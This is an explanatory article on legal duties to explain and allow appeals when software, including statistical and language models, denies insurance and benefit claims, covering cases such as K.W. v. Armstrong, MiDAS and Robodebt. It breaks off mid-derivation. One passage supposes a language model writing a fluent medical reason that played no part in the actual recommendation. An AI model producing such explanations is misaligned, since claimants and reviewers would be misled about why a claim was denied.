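# Explanation and appeal duties when AI systems deny insurance and benefit claims

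## How software denies a claim and which legal duties follow

Insurers, lenders and government benefit agencies use software to help them refuse, cut or end payments. The software may be a list of billing codes written decades ago or a statistical model trained last year. In either case, US and European law often requires the organisation to tell the person affected why and to let them challenge the result. Legislators now call an organisation that uses such a system the deployer, whether or not it built the system. The notice is the letter or message in which the deployer gives its decision, its reasons and the way to object.

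Health insurance has the best published figures on the use of AI to deny claims, but they are limited. In a survey by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which Stanford Law School's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* dates to 2024, 84% of 93 large health insurers in 16 states reported using AI. According to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), that figure includes disease-management programmes as well as coverage decisions, so it does not show how many denials involved AI. It is also unknown whether automation increases the number of wrongful denials. *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026), by MACPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid (the public health programme for people with low incomes), found no study comparing denials with and without automation.

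### One request, from submission to appeal

Suppose a doctor asks a Medicaid health plan to pay for a power wheelchair. The plan requires approval before the supplier delivers the chair, which is called prior authorization. The doctor's office sends a diagnosis code, a billing code for the chair and some clinical notes, perhaps by fax, and software converts them into fields it can compare. Errors can occur at this stage if a note is missing, a code is mistyped or the software misreads a page. One state official told MACPAC that people on Medicaid may also have fewer electronic records than the general population, which would give any system less information to use.

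The software then matches the fields against the plan's criteria or computes a score from them. The rule it applies may be wrong even when the record is accurate. *Principles for Fairer, More Responsive Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Machledt and Edwards, 2023), written for the National Health Law Program, a legal advocacy group, describes a home care screening tool that systematically failed to find people with cerebral palsy eligible because its coding instructions did not match the programme's own criteria. A person would not see this error by reading her own file.

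The next step, if there is one, is human sign-off. The states and plans that told MACPAC they automate decisions all said that the tool either approves a request or refers it to a clinician, and that only the clinician may deny it on medical grounds. One state lets its system deny requests without human review for administrative reasons, such as an incomplete form, and tells the provider to resubmit. These accounts are self-reported, and no federal rule requires states to ask their Medicaid plans whether or how they automate decisions. Clinician review also adds little if the clinician skims the file or the screen presents the case in a way that encourages agreement. KFF mentions a Labor Department case against a large claims administrator that allegedly denied claims in bulk without individually reviewing medical need. The administrator settled, and the allegations did not necessarily involve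 AI.

If the plan refuses the wheelchair, it sends a notice. The reason given may be too vague to act on, or a stock phrase that has little to do with what caused the denial. The patient can then appeal to someone with the power to reverse the decision. The appeal corrects the mistake only if that person checks the record and the score themselves, because a reviewer who accepts both will reach the same answer.

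### Four kinds of system

The simplest system is a fixed rule that matches codes. It approves a claim if the diagnosis is on a list, and otherwise refers the claim for review or refuses it. MACPAC's interviewees reported rules-based tools more often than any other kind. Explaining such a decision means stating which condition the claim met or failed.

An additive formula gives each answer a number of points and sums them:

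score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Each x is a fact about the person, and each b is the weight the formula gives it. An invented home-care formula might start everyone at 10 hours a week, add 6 for someone who needs help eating and add 4 for someone who needs help dressing. A woman who needs both kinds of help gets 20 hours. If next year's assessor records that she dresses herself, she gets 16, and anyone who has the weights and the answers can see why she lost 4 hours. *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations*, by Brown, Richardson and colleagues, describes how Idaho's Medicaid budget tool likewise turned an assessor's scores for needs such as feeding and dressing into a sum of money.

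A trained statistical model gets its weights from past cases instead of from a policy-maker's choice. It typically predicts an outcome, such as how long a patient will need a nursing home, which is the kind of prediction at issue in the lawsuits over UnitedHealth's nH Predict. The line between such a model and an additive formula is blurred, because an agency can also derive a formula's weights from old data. The distinction that matters for giving reasons is whether a person could do the calculation by hand. Many trained models combine their inputs in ways that leave no separate contribution for each input, and one state official told MACPAC that AI is not auditable the way older methods are. Gaps in the training data also carry over to the model. A provider representative warned the commission that data from commercial insurance do not reflect the patients or services that Medicaid covers.

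Last, a language model can read the clinical notes and draft a summary, a recommendation or the notice itself. States told MACPAC that they use generative AI for supporting tasks, such as making faxed requests searchable or summarising reviewers' notes when answering appeals. A language model that drafts denials would create a problem that the other systems don't, because it can write a fluent medical reason even if that reason played no part in the recommendation.

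### Explanation and contestation

An explanation duty is a legal obligation to tell the affected person the reasons for a decision. A contestation duty is a legal obligation to let that person challenge the decision before someone with the power to change it. A deployer can owe only one of these duties, or owe both and meet only one.

A useful appeal depends heavily on an adequate explanation. Machledt and Edwards give the example of an applicant who learns only that her income is too high. Without the figure the agency used, she cannot tell whether it counted a job she has left or somebody else's wages, so she cannot judge whether an appeal is worth the trouble or which payslip to bring. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote in *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank & Trust Co* (1950) that the right to be heard "has little reality or worth unless one is informed". People may also not know that an automated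 system was involved. The National Health Law Program's *Fairness in Automated Decision-Making Systems* therefore asks that a person be able to identify first that a system had a part in the decision, then what its error was, and then how to get that error remedied.

Someone can win an appeal without knowing why the claim was denied if she sends in all her medical records and a new reviewer reads them properly. But this works best for people with a helpful doctor or a lawyer, and it leaves a faulty rule in place for the next applicant.

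### Where the duty comes from

Under the Constitution's guarantee of procedural due process, in the Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, a government agency cannot take away a benefit to which a person is entitled without fair notice and some kind of hearing. Regulations add detail. For example, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Notice* provisions for Medicaid generally require an agency to send written notice at least 10 days before it ends or reduces someone's coverage. The notice must give the specific reasons, cite the regulations or change in law that support the action, and explain how to get a hearing and when coverage continues while the hearing is pending.

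A private insurer is not the government, so its own denials ordinarily fall outside the Due Process Clause. It must instead follow the policy it sold, state insurance law and, for most employer health plans, ERISA, a 1974 federal statute that also limits the remedies members can seek in court. The ERISA regulation, *Claims procedure* in the Code of Federal Regulations, is stricter in places than the Medicaid one. A health plan that denies a claim must state, in language the member can understand, its specific reasons, the plan provisions behind them and any further material needed to complete the claim. If it relied on an internal rule, guideline, protocol or "other similar criterion", it must supply the text or offer a free copy. If it found the treatment medically unnecessary, it must explain how it applied its clinical judgment to that patient, or offer to do so.

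The member then has at least 180 days to appeal. The person deciding the appeal must not defer to the first decision, and cannot be the person who made it or that person's subordinate. If the appeal involves a medical question, the plan must consult a health professional who had no part in the original denial. Members usually have to complete these internal appeals before suing, a requirement called exhaustion, but a plan that fails to follow the appeal procedure cannot hold them to it.

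The regulation contains nothing specific to software. KFF points out that the Labor Department has not yet interpreted what a "full and fair" review means when an AI tool was involved, and a plan could dispute whether a model's score is a "criterion" that it must disclose. Several states have written rules for AI in coverage decisions, but ERISA preempts, or overrides, most state insurance law for employers that pay claims out of their own funds, and most workers with employer coverage are in such plans. For Medicare and Medicaid plans run by private insurers, federal programme rules dictate notices and appeals.

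A refused loan applicant has no constitutional or contractual right to the loan. Her right to reasons comes from federal credit statutes, which require the lender to send an adverse action notice, usually made up of short standard phrases called reason codes. The statutes also let her dispute mistakes in her credit file but give her no general right to appeal the refusal, so credit is the clearest case of a right to an explanation without a full right to contest the decision.

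### Three Supreme Court decisions

Litigants against benefit agencies repeatedly cite three cases, all older than the systems in dispute. One of them, *Mullane*, concerned a New York bank that had pooled 113 small trusts, worth nearly $3 million in total, and asked a court to approve its accounts. Approval would end any claim the beneficiaries had against the bank for mismanagement. The bank notified them through a newspaper advertisement that did not name them. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted this for people the bank could not trace, but rejected it for those whose addresses it had on file. The Court held that a sender must use the means that someone who actually wanted to inform the person might reasonably adopt, since "process which is a mere gesture is not due process". The opinion concerns notice that a case is pending, but it also requires the notice to convey the necessary information,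 and lawyers rely on that requirement when they challenge an unreadable letter.

Twenty years later, the U.S. Supreme Court decided in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) what a welfare agency must do before it stops paying. In New York City, a caseworker already discussed any doubts with the recipient, a supervisor sent a letter with reasons, and the recipient had seven days to request a review by a higher official and respond in writing. A full hearing came only after payments had stopped. The Court found no constitutional fault in the content or form of the notice, but it held the procedure inadequate because recipients could not appear before the official who decided, speak to that official or question the witnesses against them. It reasoned that wrongly cutting off aid to people with no other means takes away what they live on while they wait. The Court therefore required a hearing before payments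 stopped, led by an impartial official who had not taken part in the decision under review. That official had to state the reasons for the decision and the evidence relied on.

The majority conceded that the state would probably never recover money paid to ineligible people in the meantime. Justice Black, dissenting, thought the decision paralysed the government's efforts to protect itself. He also complained that it rested on the justices' own sense of fairness, which left no way to predict how the Court would weigh the competing interests in the next case.

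*Mathews v. Eldridge* supplied a method for striking that balance. The Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976) reprints the opinion. Eldridge had drawn disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his physician and a psychiatric consultant, and wrote to him that it had tentatively found his disability over. He replied that he had arthritis of the spine and not, as the file had it, a strained back. The agency ended his benefits anyway, and he sued for a hearing of the *Goldberg* kind before the cut-off. He lost. The Court weighed three factors:

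1. the private interest at stake;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive someone of it, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

On the first, the Court expected less hardship than in *Goldberg* because disability benefits do not depend on financial need, although it accepted that a wrongly terminated worker could wait more than a year for a final decision. On the second, it thought written medical reports were more reliable than written evidence about the disputed personal facts of a welfare case. On the third, it thought hearings on demand would be expensive and that deserving claimants might bear part of the cost.

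Eldridge's supporters pointed to how often appeals succeeded. The parties' figures for the reversal rate ranged from 3.3% overall to 58.6% of appealed reconsideration decisions, depending on the denominator. The Court called such figures relevant but not controlling, partly because claimants could add new evidence at every stage. The overturn rate, the share of appealed denials that reviewers reverse, comes up in nearly every later dispute about automated denial and has the same limitation there.

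In *Mathews*, a disability claimant received the agency's reasons, a summary of the evidence and access to his whole file before his benefits were cut off. The Court accepted a weaker means of contesting the decision partly because the explanation was so full, so an agency that sends only a score cannot easily rely on the same reasoning. The Court also judged the risk of error by the general run of cases, not rare exceptions. A caseworker's mistake may be such an exception, but a coding error recurs in every file that meets its condition. The third factor, which includes the government's costs, can favor the agency because, as Machledt and Edwards observe, some benefit systems came without any means of auditing them, and adding one later is expensive.

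### Four things a notice can disclose

"Tell the person why" covers at least four different disclosures. The invented home-care formula shows how they come apart.

| What the deployer discloses | In the home-care example | What the person can check |
|---|---|---|
| The data used | The assessor recorded that you dress without help | Whether the fact is true |
| The standard applied | Needing help with dressing adds 4 hours a week | Whether the standard is lawful and fits the case |
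| The reason in this case | Your hours fell from 20 to 16 because the answer on dressing changed | Whether the cut follows, and what would undo it |
| How the model works in general | The state set the weights from a sample of past care plans | Whether the design is sound for anybody |

Both the Medicaid and the ERISA rules require a notice to give the reason in the person's own case and at least part of the standard. Courts have gone further on the standard in benefit cases, where the National Health Law Program has used due process to make states reveal "ascertainable standards", meaning the criteria for a decision as well as its result. An agency can more easily leave out the data, as it did for the applicant with the unexplained income figure. Neither rule requires the notice to describe how the deployer's model works in general. A technical manual would seldom help a claimant with ten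 days to act, though it might help her lawyer. A claimant cannot tell from her own letter whether the model relies on an unrepresentative set of past cases, and a vendor's claim that its tool is proprietary can keep everyone else from finding out.

The first two disclosures require good records and a willingness to share them, but no understanding of how the model works. What the third requires depends on the kind of system. With a fixed rule, the deployer looks up which branch of the rule applied. With an additive formula, it compares two sums. With a trained model too complex to work through by hand, it needs a separate method to produce a reason, either feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the responsibility for the output, or a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the decision to change.

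## Idaho's Medicaid budget formula

Idaho runs a Medicaid programme for adults with developmental disabilities who qualify for care in an institution but choose to live at home or in the community. It pays for services such as nursing, delivered meals, help with chores and supported jobs. The programme had 3,288 participants in July 2013, according to federal appeals judges Smith and Clifton in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015). Each year the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare calculates a budget for each participant, and the cost of that person's services must stay within it.

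In the autumn of 2011 many of these budgets fell. Richard Eppink, a lawyer at the ACLU of Idaho, said people were contacting him about cuts of 20 or 30 percent (Stanley, 2017, *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted In Idaho ACLU Case*). Courthouse News Service reported that some of those who later sued had lost more than half. Eppink expected the state to explain the cuts, but it replied that the formula was a trade secret. Twelve participants sued in January 2012. About two weeks later a federal judge ordered the state to restore their services and, by Eppink's account, to disclose the formula.

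### How the tool set a budget

The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes the process. An assessor working for a contractor visits the participant, usually with a guardian or relative present, and looks at medical records. The assessor then fills in by hand a needs inventory of about six pages. For toileting, for example, the choices are "independent", "supervision", "assistance" and "total support". The assessor types the answers into a computer form, and the department's software attaches a dollar amount to each. A second questionnaire, the Scales of Independent Behavior – Revised (SIB-R), scores the participant's abilities and problem behaviours, and those scores also affect the budget.

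The software begins with a fixed sum, the constant, and adds or subtracts an amount for each answer. The court used a plaintiff it called K.C. as its example, with her figures for 2011 to 2012:

| Step | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | $24,476.75 | $24,476.75 |
| Age | −$3,190.68 | $21,286.07 |
| Living situation | +$8,881.87 | $30,167.94 |

The software then made similar additions and subtractions to reach K.C.'s final budget. Anyone with the list of amounts and her answers could have checked the result with a calculator.

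Statistical software had estimated the amounts from past records, so the tool was a trained model as well as a simple sum. The department revised it in July 2011. Smith and Clifton record that the department changed the weights, dropped some questions (including whether the person needed help with mobility) and cut the constant from $54,965.65 to $24,476.75. The new formula also gave weight to a person's living situation, which returned some of the money to people such as K.C., so the smaller constant did not take $30,000 from everybody. Some people still came out much worse, and they could not have worked out why from what the department sent them.

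### A figure without a reason

The 2011 notice confirmed that the person was eligible, mentioned the needs inventory and a review of the case file, and gave a dollar figure. It did not explain why the figure had gone down.

A budget of this kind can fall for two quite different reasons, and the arithmetic separates them. Write b for last year's weights and x for last year's answers, and b′ and x′ for this year's. Then:

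change in budget = (b₀′ − b₀) + Σ(bᵢ′ − bᵢ)xᵢ + Σbᵢ′(xᵢ′ − xᵢ)

The sign Σ means "add up over all the questions". The first two terms measure the effect of the department's changes to the formula when the person's answers stay the same. The last term measures the effect of changes in the person's recorded answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old formula paid $5,000 for needing help with mobility and the new one pays nothing. A man who still cannot walk loses $5,000 although his answers are the same as before. Disputing the assessment would not help him, because the formula caused the cut. A woman whose assessor wrongly recorded that she can now dress herself would need to dispute the assessment. The 2011 notice gave neither of them a way to tell whether the formula or their recorded answers had caused the cut.

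The department argued that it owed no explanation because a lower budget was only a calculation, and no services would end until it had reviewed the participant's plan for the coming year. It also argued that participants had no claim to any budget beyond the current year, and that an appeal might restore the money anyway. Smith and Clifton rejected all of these arguments. They reasoned that the budget in practice capped what a person could receive, and that a state cannot reduce an entitlement by pointing to its own procedure for reviewing it. The chance to appeal did not remove the need for an explanation, because one of the main purposes of a notice is to let people prepare their appeal. Due process required reasons "in sufficient detail that the affected party can prepare a responsive defense". The judges were reviewing a preliminary order, so they decided only that the participants would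 probably win, under both the Constitution and the Medicaid notice rules.

In March 2012 the department proposed a new notice with the full budget calculation and the needs inventory attached. The trial judge rejected it because it would have given participants every number in the current year's budget without explaining why the budget differed from the previous year's. He rejected a second version in 2014 for the same reason.

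The third version, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho considered in 2016 after four years of litigation over notices, was nearly adequate. The remaining defect was in the form's layout. One of the boxes for the assessor to tick covered any change the assessor had "observed or verified". The court noted that an assessor who had relied on someone else's remark that a man could now dress himself might tick that box and write nothing more, and the man would not know what he had to rebut. The judge suggested separate boxes for "observed" and "verified", with a space to explain how the assessor had verified the change.

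### How the department built the formula

Once the plaintiffs' experts had the formula, they could examine the data behind it. The department had started with 3,512 participant records from 2009 and 2010. It discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong. In 643 of the rest, the Medicaid number matched nothing in its systems. Others had incomplete payment totals or impossible entries, such as a budget of $24 million for one person. The department loaded 998 records into its statistical software, which could use only 733 of them. It did not find out at the time what was wrong with the others, but a later analysis found that they lacked crucial answers from the needs assessment.

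The usable records were therefore 21% of those gathered. (The court wrote that 66% of the original sample went unused, which is right only if the count starts after the first 1,300 records had been excluded.) The department replied that the final sample was still statistically significant. This is a weak answer because a sample of 733, which may be large enough to estimate a formula like this, is reliable only if the people in it resemble the people left out. The department's own analyst had found that one region, around the city of Caldwell, was substantially underrepresented because its record-keeping had changed. The judge added that, with so many known errors, there were probably others nobody had noticed.

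The department did not believe the tool worked for everyone. A programme manager estimated that about 15% of the roughly 3,600 participants (about 540 people) had a calculated budget that might need raising, and the analyst estimated that up to 10% (about 360 people) had inadequate budgets. The department said that the average participant spent less than the authorised budget. The judge accepted that this might be true but considered it irrelevant, because the people with the greatest needs could still face serious shortfalls.

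For a time, department staff reviewed the tool's figures in a stage called reconsideration, and they raised 62% of budgets. This shows that people who looked at individual cases often disagreed with the formula, although, like any overturn rate, it does not show that 62% of all budgets were too low. The department then abolished the stage. It also knew it should recalibrate the tool every year but had not, and it had never counted how many participants received too little. The programme manager testified that the department had meant to test the tool regularly but had stopped on legal advice because of the lawsuit.

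### Why an appeal could not repair a budget

Once reconsideration was no longer available, participants who thought their budgets were too low had to appeal. One of two programme managers first reviewed the file informally. Under a 2011 state law, the managers could raise a budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it. Neither the law nor any regulation defined the phrase. One manager testified that she used her own judgment and looked for documents such as a psychological evaluation or a physician's report. If the manager refused an increase, the department told participants that they had lost but not why.

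The next stage was a hearing, but the hearing officer could only uphold the department's decision or send the case back for the department to reconsider, and could not change a budget or approve a service. Either side could then ask the department's director to review the result. This falls well short of the contestation duty the Supreme Court described in *Goldberg*, where the impartial official who heard the case also decided it.

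Participants also lacked the evidence to challenge their scores. The SIB-R booklet runs to about 20 pages, and assessors copied scores by hand from page to page and added them up. A difference of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could look at the questions and answers but could not copy them, and the department kept the booklet out of hearings. Its publisher had objected that copying would reduce its sales and let people prepare their answers in advance. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho weighed those concerns under the *Mathews* test and found that they did not justify the ban. Nobody could prove a scoring error without the scores, and the department could protect the publisher by disclosing only the relevant pages under a confidentiality order.

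Many participants could not have handled an appeal even with the documents. In March 2015, 859 participants had no legal guardian and did not live with a close relative. A service coordinator, whose job is to help participants plan their services, testified that most of her clients could not read the notice and almost none could fill in a hearing request. She spent many hours preparing a case and another two to four on the hearing, and the department did not pay for that work. The programme manager answered "I'm not aware that we do anything" when asked how the department made sure that someone with no family and no willing volunteer could appeal.

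### The 2016 orders

In March 2016 the judge held that the tool was unreliable enough to deprive participants of their benefits arbitrarily, which violated due process. This went further than the rulings on notice, because it meant that a perfectly clear letter would not have saved the formula. The two sides' experts disagreed about how to repair it, so he did not impose a design. He gave the department 90 days to file four plans:

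1. to let participants see the SIB-R material they needed and use it on appeal;
2. to secure a suitable representative for every participant before confirming a budget cut;
3. to define "health and safety" and list the documents that would prove it;
4. to improve the tool and test it regularly.

He also preliminarily approved a partial settlement that gave participants access to the budget formulas and their data and made the formulas public.

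The parties settled the remaining class claims later that year. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2016) set a "Bridge Period" that runs from the court's approval until a new budget model is fully in use. During that time, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*, each person's budget stays at the highest level they have received since July 2011, and the department pays trained representatives to help with appeals. The order stopping the cuts had restored about $30 million a year in assistance, according to the National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*. That order has probably mattered more to the people affected than any explanation they received.

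### A vendor's secret manual

The settlement set a two-year goal for the new model. The department chose a different assessment, the Supports Intensity Scale – Adult Version (SIS-A), which the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities (AAIDD) publishes. An assessor and the participant go through 49 items and try to agree on ratings from 0 to 4 for what type of support is needed, how often and for how long. The department would turn the ratings into a support level, use a table to look up which services someone with the participant's support level and kind of home was likely to use, and multiply the service hours by the rates.

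It proposed to send participants nearly all of this, including their ratings, the scoring key and the method for calculating the budget. It would not send the user's manual, which tells assessors what to consider when they choose a rating. Lawyers for the participants asked that participants notified of a cut be able to get the manual on request if they signed an acknowledgment of the copyright. AAIDD refused to let participants have the manual under any circumstances, although it sold the manual on its website.

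The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho ruled against the department in its *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2023). Magistrate Judge Candy Dale found that, without the manual, the assessment was a "black box" in which participants would see "only certain inputs and outputs". They could not show that an assessor had departed from instructions they had never read. She held that due process might require disclosing the manual, or parts of it, once a person had notice of a cut. She did not order the department to give everyone a copy, and suggested that independent assessors with access to it could help participants instead. The department had offered a reassessment by a different assessor, but she doubted this would do more than postpone the problem.

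AAIDD had already let its contract with the state's assessment company lapse at the end of June 2023. The ruling withstood another challenge in March 2024, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025), and the department, which had missed a June 2022 court deadline, had to start looking for a tool again.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (March 2025), the latest order found in the case, held the department in civil contempt. The judge faulted the department for putting off the new tool during a period of extra federal pandemic funding without asking the court for more time, though he thought even this a close call. He did not hold it in contempt over the secret manual. He found that it had chosen the SIS-A reasonably, after a working group that included the participants' lawyers had compared three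 tools without anyone asking whether the manual was public. He ordered the department to pay a year of the lawyers' monitoring costs but refused to rewrite the protections of the Bridge Period. After thirteen years on the case, he wrote that "federal courts aren't at their best when supervising complex settlement agreements".

The department's critics and defenders still disagree about the delay. According to a document published with Senate committee minutes (Idaho Legislature, 2026), the Medicaid division was on course for June 2022 until the participants' lawyers raised new concerns that spring. In November 2024, the court appointed a special master, who now oversees the search. The Idaho Council on Developmental Disabilities' *Community NOW!* reported in September 2025 that the state had narrowed the choice to three assessments and expected to pick one by year's end. The ACLU of Idaho's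 case page, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, still listed no new system in use when it was updated that November.

### Arkansas and Houston

Arkansas lost a similar case on different grounds. In 2016 the state stopped relying on nurses' judgment to set Medicaid home-care hours and began using an algorithm that sorted people into groups by their assessment answers. Many people lost hours. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order against the new system because the agency had probably failed to give the public proper notice when it adopted the rule. The plaintiffs did not have to show that the algorithm was inaccurate or that the letters they received were unclear. Their victory was limited, since an agency can fix this defect by publishing the same formula for public comment.

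The Houston teachers' case concerned jobs rather than benefits and involved a more complicated model. The school district rated teachers by how much their students' test scores grew compared with the state average. A private company, SAS, calculated the ratings with software it treated as a trade secret, and the district did not check them and had no means to. In *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith refused to dismiss the teachers' claim that this denied them due process. The teachers' expert had been unable to reproduce the scores, even with much more access than any teacher would get. The scores also depended on one another, so correcting one teacher's data could change every other teacher's score, and the district told teachers it would not rerun the analysis to fix a single mistake.

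The district argued that the Constitution did not entitle teachers to put SAS out of business. The judge agreed, and concluded that the remedy was "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". The ruling came before trial, so it settled only that the claim could go forward. The later outcome in Idaho was similar, in that no court forced AAIDD to publish anything, but the state lost the tool. A vendor's secrecy is thus a poor defence for a public agency, though upholding that principle can be expensive. According to the ACLU of Idaho, 20 other states and the District of Columbia were using the same assessment at the time of the 2023 ruling.

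### Whether the formula was hard to interpret

K.C. and the other participants needed to see last year's answers and weights next to this year's, with the assessor's reason for any changed answer. They also needed a written standard for getting more money, someone with the power to grant it and, in many cases, a person to help them ask. The department could have provided all of this without any method for explaining models, because comparing the two years' spreadsheets would have shown the reason for each cut.

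Even so, the department's staff did not understand their own tool. Eppink told Stanley that when he questioned officials under oath about how the assessment became a dollar figure, each named a colleague who would know, until they were "pointing around in a circle". This happened because no one had the job of understanding the whole process and people tended to trust a number that came out of a computer, not because of the mathematics.

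It was harder to tell whether the weights were any good, because the formula alone didn't show that. K.C. could have known why the software took $3,190.68 off for her age and still not known whether people her age needed that much less help. Finding out meant checking the data and comparing budgets with people's actual needs, which Eppink said cost his side about $50,000. The Houston case comes closer to a problem of interpretability, since the scores took many layers of calculation and each depended on all the others. But secrecy also made the scores hard to understand. The teachers' expert, who had far greater access to the code than any teacher, testified that the scores would remain a "black box" to anyone without the company's equations, source code and decision rules.

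## Automated fraud and debt findings in Michigan and Australia

Idaho's formula cut future payments, while government agencies in Michigan and Australia used software to decide that people had already been overpaid, then demanded the money back. Recipients had to disprove the accusation. If they did not reply, the agency usually decided against them, so it mattered a great deal whether they received the notice and could understand it.

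### Fraud findings in Michigan

In 2011, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency and private contractors began developing software meant to decide as much of each claim as possible without staff. The software, called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), cost $47 million and went live in 2013.

The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, explained in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) that the agency had programmed MiDAS with logic trees, which are chains of fixed rules. The software found fraud if a claimant did not return a fact-finding questionnaire or chose certain answers from a multiple-choice list. An unreturned form is poor evidence that someone meant to cheat, because people also fail to return forms when they have moved or don't see why the form matters.

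The Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), an early ruling in the same case, took as true the plaintiffs' allegations about what happened next. They alleged that benefits stopped immediately and that the software added heavy penalties, even for people who had never received any benefits. The agency then took money from wages and federal tax refunds. According to the plaintiffs, most claimants learned of the finding only after the time to appeal had run out, and the agency did not answer their calls.

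Even claimants who received the agency's forms might not have understood them. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan later found that the forms did not adequately inform claimants of the fraud accusation. In April 2016, state auditors had already found that the agency's notices in 2014 were so inadequate that people could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

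Agency records obtained by the Detroit Free Press also point to a major fault in how MiDAS imported data, according to the newspaper's article in Government Technology, *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. As a result, MiDAS often accused people of fraud without all the information needed to judge whether they had committed it.

### What the 93% error rate covers

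MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between October 2013 and August 2015. The agency, working with the U.S. Department of Labor, went back over 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). (The Sixth Circuit attributed this review to the state's Auditor General.)

The computer had decided these cases alone. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) separates them from roughly 28,000 others that the computer had identified but in which staff had some involvement. The 93% therefore does not apply to every fraud finding of the period. It also does not mean that 93% of the people owed nothing, since an agency can overpay someone because of an honest mistake.

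Open Minds reported a 92% error rate, based on the auditors' finding that fraud findings held up in only 8% of appeals. That figure is an overturn rate, and it leaves out everyone who missed the appeal deadline. But a review that did not depend on who had appealed produced almost the same number, which suggests that the people who never appealed had cases about as strong as those who did.

In August 2017, Michigan's unemployment agency announced that it had finished checking both groups and was refunding more than $20.8 million (*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017).

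### Suing Michigan's officials and the state

The agency stopped automatic fraud findings in August 2015. It settled a federal lawsuit in early 2017 and acknowledged in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) that the agreement codified practices it had already adopted. People who had lost wages or tax refunds also wanted compensation, which was much harder to get.

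The *Cahoo* plaintiffs sued individual officials and companies, including SAS, which had calculated Houston's teacher ratings. The officials claimed qualified immunity, which protects public employees from damages unless they violated a right that was already clearly established. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit let one claim against them proceed, which alleged that they had deprived people of property without adequate notice or a prior hearing. The district court later dismissed some defendants after considering who had helped develop the agency's unconstitutional policies and forms, but it refused immunity to two officials, Sharon Moffet-Massey and Stephen Geskey. In 2023 the Sixth Circuit reversed that refusal and held that both were immune.

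It is also difficult to hold a vendor responsible for a system like this, because the vendor can reply that the agency chose the damaging rule, which treated a failure to respond as fraud.

Grant Bauserman and two other claimants sued the agency itself under the due process clause of Michigan's constitution. The first dispute was over whether they had sued in time. In 2019 the state's supreme court decided that their claims arose when the agency seized their tax refunds or wages, according to the Michigan Court of Appeals' *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency*. Even counting from then, one of the three had sued too late. An earlier start date, such as the date of the notice, would have barred claims by many more people, including some who never saw the notice.

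The agency then argued that the state constitution gave no right to damages. In its *Supplemental Reply Brief* (2021), it pointed out that Michigan's judges had relied on federal case law when they first suggested such a remedy in 1987, and that the federal courts had since undermined that case law. The court ruled against the agency, with three of the seven justices dissenting.

In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), a majority of the Michigan Supreme Court held that people can recover damages for violations of their constitutional rights. The Institute for Justice's *Implied Right of Action for Damages is Available in Michigan* quotes two exceptions, which apply if the constitution gives another branch of government the job of enforcing the right or if another branch has already provided an adequate remedy. About 40,000 workers could benefit, according to Bloomberg Law's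 *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022). The state settled for $20 million in October 2022.

### How Robodebt averaged income

Australia's scheme, known as Robodebt, ran from July 2015 to November 2019. It claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026).

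The Department of Human Services, which ran the Centrelink benefits programme, had compared benefit records with tax records for years. Recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, while employers typically reported a total for the year. When the records did not match, a compliance officer could check the file, contact the recipient and ask the employer for details. The department found about 300,000 mismatches a year and investigated roughly 20,000. Under Robodebt, it planned about 783,000 interventions in 2016–17. It could handle that many only by making recipients find the evidence and having the software fill any gaps with an average.

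A short example shows why this produced false debts. A woman earns $2,600 in the first four weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses her job, and claims benefit for the remaining nine weeks. Each week she truthfully reports that she earned nothing. The tax record has only the total, so the software calculates:

$2,600 ÷ 13 = $200 a week

All nine of her reports now look false. Suppose the benefit is $300 a week and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100. The software calculates that she should have received $250 a week and bills her for 9 × $50 = $450, although she owes nothing.

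The same thing can happen to anyone whose pay varies. If yᵢ is her real income in week i and ȳ is the average, the differences cancel out over the whole period:

Σ(ȳ − yᵢ) = 0

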